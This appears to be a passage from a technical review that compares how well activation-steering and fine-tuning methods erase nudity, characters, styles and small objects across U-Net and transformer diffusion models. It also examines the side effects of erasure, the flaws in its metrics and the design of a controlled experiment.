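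| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, from the graph | 65.7% | 33.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, active together with red | 41.4% | 57.6% |

Choosing features from the graph worked better on both models, so the advantage is not specific to schnell. But on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method destroyed the object in a third of the images. A vision-language model judged the Stable Diffusion results, while a person judged the schnell results without knowing which method had produced each image.

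## Comparing erasure results and side effects across architectures

Steering clearly changes images in U-Nets, transformers with cross-attention and transformers with joint attention, but it is harder to tell whether it works equally well in all three. This is because most published erasure results come from CASteer, which has been run only on models with cross-attention, and SHIFT, which has been run only on models with joint attention.

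### Nudity counts on six models

Both papers count NudeNet detections on I2P. The table compares SHIFT in its main configuration to CASteer with clipping at its default strength. The percentages are calculated from the papers' totals. The last column leaves out buttocks, feet, bellies and armpits, which make up about two thirds of the detections on unmodified FLUX.1.

| Model | Backbone and text route | Method | Detections | Reduction | Reduction, breasts and genitals only |
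|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net, cross-attention | CASteer | 646 to 7 | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| SDXL | U-Net, cross-attention | CASteer | 282 to 26 | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| SANA | transformer, cross-attention | CASteer | 91 to 2 | 97.8% | 95.2% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | transformer, joint attention | SHIFT | 612 to 105 | 82.8% | 83.0% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | transformer, joint attention | SHIFT | 605 to 152 | 74.9% | 82.9% |
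| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | transformer, joint attention | SHIFT | 267 to 29 | 89.1% | 88.0% |

The joint-attention models have the three smallest reductions. The backbone does not explain this, because SANA is a transformer and its result lies between those of the two U-Nets. How text enters the model might explain it, but the joint-attention models were also tested with a different method from the others, so the gap could equally reflect a difference between CASteer and SHIFT.

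The ranking also depends on steering strength. On SDXL, Gaintseva and colleagues report that CASteer leaves 89 detections at half its default strength (a 68% reduction) and 10 at twice the default (a 96% reduction). On schnell, SHIFT without its gate leaves 52 detections at its strongest setting, a 91.5% reduction. This is slightly better than CASteer's default on SDXL, but it lowers prompt match more.

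Other settings differ too. Konovalova and colleagues generated the FLUX.1 images for this test at 512 by 512 pixels, while SDXL and SANA normally produce images of 1,024 by 1,024. Both papers use a detection threshold of 0.6, but only Konovalova and colleagues name the detector version, NudeNet 3.4.2 with its bundled 320n model. They seem to have taken the starting count for dev from the EraseAnything paper rather than from their own unsteered run, so the 74.9% may be based on images made under different conditions.

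Starting counts also affect comparisons of percentage reductions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have the same architecture, but Gaintseva and colleagues count 646 detections on one and 485 on the other. On SANA, one detection more or less changes the reduction by 1.1 percentage points. Some categories can also rise while the total falls. On schnell, SHIFT reduced detections of female breasts and genitals from 190 to 22, but detections of male ones rose from 10 to 12.

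### The same method on different models

Several older erasure methods have results on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1. They change weights rather than steer activations, but their results show how much a method's performance can vary between models. The table gives the reduction in NudeNet detections, again calculated from the totals in the two papers.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX.1 [schnell] | FLUX.1 [dev] |
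|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.8% | 40.5% | 71.4% |
| ESD (on 1.4, the ESD-x variant) | 51.7% | 30.4% | 16.4% |
| Concept Ablation | 29.7% increase | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| MACE | 83.1% | – | 57.7% |

UCE performs as well on dev as on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but much worse on schnell. Schnell and dev have the same architecture and almost the same number of detections before erasure, so distillation or the experimental set-up must explain the difference. Concept Ablation, a fine-tuning method, appears to increase nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 646 detections to 838. Some of these figures may therefore come from runs with different settings.

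Konovalova and colleagues point out that researchers adapted several of these methods to FLUX.1 without recommended settings, which makes the results hard to reproduce. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), a paper on a training-free erasure method for flow models, takes some of its baselines from the migration code in the EraseAnything repository. Different papers' results for the same baseline may therefore share choices about how to adapt it, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

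A method can also have opposite effects on two joint-attention transformers. Xue and colleagues adapted SAFREE, which filters unwanted concepts out of the text embeddings, to FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The share of unsafe images rose from 24.7% to 30.1% on FLUX.1 and fell from 45.7% to 36.8% on Stable Diffusion. Both models have a transformer backbone, joint attention and a pooled text embedding, so architecture in the broad sense used here cannot explain the difference.

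In Gaintseva and colleagues' comparison, SAeUron reduced detections on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 646 to 18, but Xue and colleagues' adaptation of it had little effect on FLUX.1. SafeDIG uses sparse features successfully on FLUX.1, so joint attention does not rule them out.

### Damage to related characters

The Snoopy results differ from the nudity results. The Snoopy CLIP scores cannot be compared directly between the two models, because unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 78.5 and unmodified schnell scores 28.0. The original CLIPScore formula multiplies the cosine similarity by 2.5, which may explain most of the difference, since 78.5 divided by 2.5 is 31.4.

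Percentage changes cancel such a factor, but they do not correct for different versions of CLIP. The choice of version or settings can greatly affect the score. In Gaintseva and colleagues' tables, the score on ordinary captions is 31.34 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 26.42 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two models are so similar that they are unlikely to produce this gap by themselves.

In the next table, CASteer and SHIFT both erase Snoopy, and FID compares images of Mickey Mouse before and after steering. The image sets are similar in size, about 800 for CASteer and 720 for SHIFT. The dev row uses dev's own vectors without the transformer gate, because the FIDs for the gated version look like a copying error.

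| Model and method | Change in Snoopy's CLIP score | Change in Mickey Mouse's CLIP score | FID, Mickey Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, CASteer | −38% | −5.8% | 89.6 |
| SDXL, CASteer | −35% | −6.7% | 70.7 |
| SANA, CASteer | −40% | −1.4% | 96.5 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell], SHIFT | −49% | −4.7% | 72.2 |
| FLUX.1 [dev], SHIFT | −40% | +0.9% | 32.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, SHIFT | −36% | −0.4% | 37.0 |

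Joint-attention models did no worse than cross-attention models here. SDXL and schnell come closest to a matched comparison, because steering changed their pictures of Mickey Mouse by about the same amount, and Snoopy's score fell further on schnell. On dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, Snoopy's score fell about as much as on the cross-attention models, but the pictures of Mickey Mouse changed much less.

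SHIFT's prompt gate, which CASteer lacks, may partly explain the results on schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5. A fair test would give both methods a gate or neither.

The side effects on other subjects also differ between models. With CASteer on Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID is 89.6 for Mickey Mouse, another cartoon character, but only 31.8 for a dog and 37.1 for a legislator. With SHIFT on schnell, the values are 72.2, 64.9 and 56.6, so the unrelated subjects change almost as much as Mickey Mouse. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, SHIFT gives 37.0, 18.2 and 1.6. The similar changes across subjects on schnell are therefore not a general property of SHIFT or of joint attention.

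Gaintseva and colleagues used the same method, clipping, to erase Van Gogh's style on three models. Pictures in other artists' styles changed by an average LPIPS of 0.30 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.19 on SDXL and 0.14 on SANA. The difference between the two U-Nets, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, is larger than the difference between SDXL and SANA, which is a transformer.

Erasure has a small effect on images generated from ordinary captions in all six models. Erasing nudity lowers the CLIP score by 0.25 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.08 on SDXL, 0.27 on SANA, 0.09 on schnell and 0.02 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On dev, SHIFT with vectors from schnell lowers the score by 0.22.

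Fine-tuning can erase a character with fewer side effects than steering. In Gaintseva and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the fine-tuning method DoCo reduces Snoopy's score to 49.1, about the same as CASteer's 48.5, but it changes images of Mickey Mouse less, with an FID of 31.1 compared with 89.6. However, DoCo may look precise because it responds to little besides the character's name, since it often still draws Mickey Mouse for "a mouse from Disneyland" after erasing him. It also leaves 906 nudity detections.

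### Changes outside the target

Konovalova and colleagues also measured how much the rest of an image changes when SHIFT removes a small detail. They tried to remove glasses, hats and smiles from images generated by schnell. They located the target automatically and compared everything outside it with the unsteered image from the same seed, using LPIPS and a similarity score from DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. Two people judged whether the target was still there. The figures are averages over the three tasks.

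| Strength | LPIPS outside the target | DINOv2 similarity outside the target | Target still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 85.0% |
| 10 | 0.273 | 0.782 | 79.5% |
| 20 | 0.424 | 0.652 | 72.1% |
| 30 | 0.535 | 0.539 | 49.1% |

The trade-off between erasing the target and preserving the rest of the image is poor. At a strength of 10, the target disappears from only about one image in twenty, but the surroundings change noticeably. At 30, half of the images still contain the target, and LPIPS outside it has nearly doubled. As a rough comparison, CASteer produced an LPIPS of 0.44 over whole images when it removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a task meant to change the whole picture.

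Konovalova and colleagues warn that SHIFT can alter pose and composition, and they do not claim that it preserves the background. Such changes are likely because SHIFT steers text tokens that all image tokens attend to. CASteer can leave individual image tokens unchanged, but Gaintseva and colleagues did not measure changes outside a small erased object. Nobody has therefore shown that cross-attention steering preserves the rest of the image better than SHIFT when erasing hats or glasses.

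### Automatic scores and human judgement

The small-object test also shows that a CLIP score can barely change when the images change a lot. At the highest strength, the share of images with glasses fell from 93.2% to 52.2%, according to the two annotators, who did not know which images SHIFT had steered. There was also a large change in the background. Yet the CLIP score, which the paper treats as better when higher, rose only from 30.74 to 31.30.

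CLIP does better on whole characters. Gaintseva and colleagues tested three methods of removing Snoopy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and asked people to pick out the images where each method had succeeded. People also ranked the methods by how well they preserved Mickey Mouse. The paper reports two settings of Receler, a fine-tuning method, but does not specify which one produced the images people saw.

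| Method | Images judged to contain Snoopy | CLIP score, Snoopy | Average rank for preserving Mickey Mouse (1 is best) | CLIP score, Mickey Mouse | FID, Mickey Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 44.4% | 60.9 | 1.05 | 74.4 | 22.1 |
| CASteer | 3.3% | 48.5 | 2.22 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Receler | 0% | 45.7 or 49.1 | 2.73 | 55.6 or 63.4 | 143.5 or 105.9 |

With SPM, which trains small adapters, people saw Snoopy in 44% of the pictures and judged him gone from the rest. SPM's average CLIP score of 60.9 could also describe a weakened Snoopy in every picture. An average CLIP score can therefore hide a mixture of successes and complete failures, which matters more for safety than a uniform partial effect.

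CASteer's CLIP scores for Mickey Mouse are much closer to SPM's than to Receler's, but its human rankings and FID are closer to Receler's. Rankings can exaggerate a small but consistent difference, and the study covers only three methods. Still, this disagreement is a reason not to treat a nearly unchanged CLIP score as proof that a character was fully preserved.

Correlations between automatic measures can also mislead. Wu and Summa compared a measure of trajectory stability with several perceptual measures over 553 prompts and seven steering strengths. The absolute correlations exceeded 0.65 across all strengths combined, but stayed below 0.12 at any single strength. The combined correlations were high mainly because all the measures change as steering gets stronger. A study that checks NudeNet or CLIP against human judgement should therefore compare images at the same strength, or at least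 report the combined and single-strength correlations separately.

NudeNet's detections need to be checked against human ratings for each image generator, because NudeNet may recognise nudity more reliably in photographs than in paintings, and generators differ in how often they produce each from I2P prompts. Neither the CASteer nor the SHIFT paper reports how often human raters agree with its NudeNet detections.

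### Benchmarks and independent tests

Recent benchmarks examine erasure in more depth, but mostly on one old model. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compares 13 methods for effectiveness, robustness to toxic prompts and preservation of other concepts, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues use the same model to check whether an erased concept is really gone. Every method they test changes the model's weights. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) introduces EraseBench, which measures damage to concepts other than the target. It concludes that current methods do not preserve image quality well enough and that the field needs more robust measures.

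Some newer papers test an erasure method on more than one architecture. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) applies one method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, with ten kinds of object and five artists' styles. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) extends its method to FLUX.1 [dev] and reports strong erasure there too. The methods' own developers ran these tests, and neither method is activation steering.

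Rodríguez and colleagues came closest to a cross-architecture comparison of steering when they tested their own method, activation transport, on both a distilled SDXL and FLUX.1 schnell. There seems to be no independent benchmark yet of a single steering method on both U-Nets and joint-attention transformers.

Robustness is a further gap, since Konovalova and colleagues did not test SHIFT against prompts optimised to evade it.

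### A controlled comparison

A decisive experiment would train four networks of about the same size on the same captioned images, with the same text encoder and image decoder. Two would be U-Nets and two transformers, with one of each type using cross-attention and the other joint attention. All four would leave out the pooled text embedding, so that the prompt could affect the image only through attention. Esser and colleagues have already trained a cross-attention transformer and MM-DiT under nearly matched conditions. A U-Net with full joint attention would be unusual, since even Imagen's hybrid layers do not update the text representations.

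The researchers would then apply one steering rule at a site that all four networks have, such as the image state after each block, and compute new vectors for each network from the same prompt pairs. They should test both trained and averaged vectors, with the same number of parameters in every network.

Equal nominal strengths would mean little, so the researchers should compare the networks at equal side effects. For prompts unrelated to the concept, let $x_0$ be an unsteered image, $x_\lambda$ the image from the same seed with steering strength $\lambda$, and $x_0'$ an unsteered image from another seed. One possible measure is

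$$S(\lambda)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x_\lambda,x_0)}{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x_0',x_0)} .$$

$S=0$ means that steering has not changed the image, and $S=1$ means that it has changed the image as much as a new seed would. Dividing by the variation between seeds corrects for some models producing more varied images than others.

For each network, the researchers would select prompts and seeds whose unsteered images contain the concept, then measure the share of images that still contain it after steering at, say, $S=0.2$. This would remove the problem of unequal starting counts. People who do not know which images were steered should check a sample from every network. The test should cover nudity, a character, a style and a small object, because the published results rank the models differently for nudity and for Snoopy.

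If the two joint-attention networks did worse than the two cross-attention networks, the likely cause would be how text enters the network. The backbone would be the likely cause if both transformers did worse than both U-Nets. If the joint-attention networks did worse with averaged vectors but not with trained ones, that would mean joint attention makes good directions harder to find without making the model harder to steer.

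A second round could test the site where CASteer steers by applying its rule to the cross-attention output in two of the networks and to the separately calculated text part of joint attention in the other two. The whole experiment would take less compute with SDXL, SANA and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but these models differ in training data, text encoders and size, so any gap between their results would have several possible causes.
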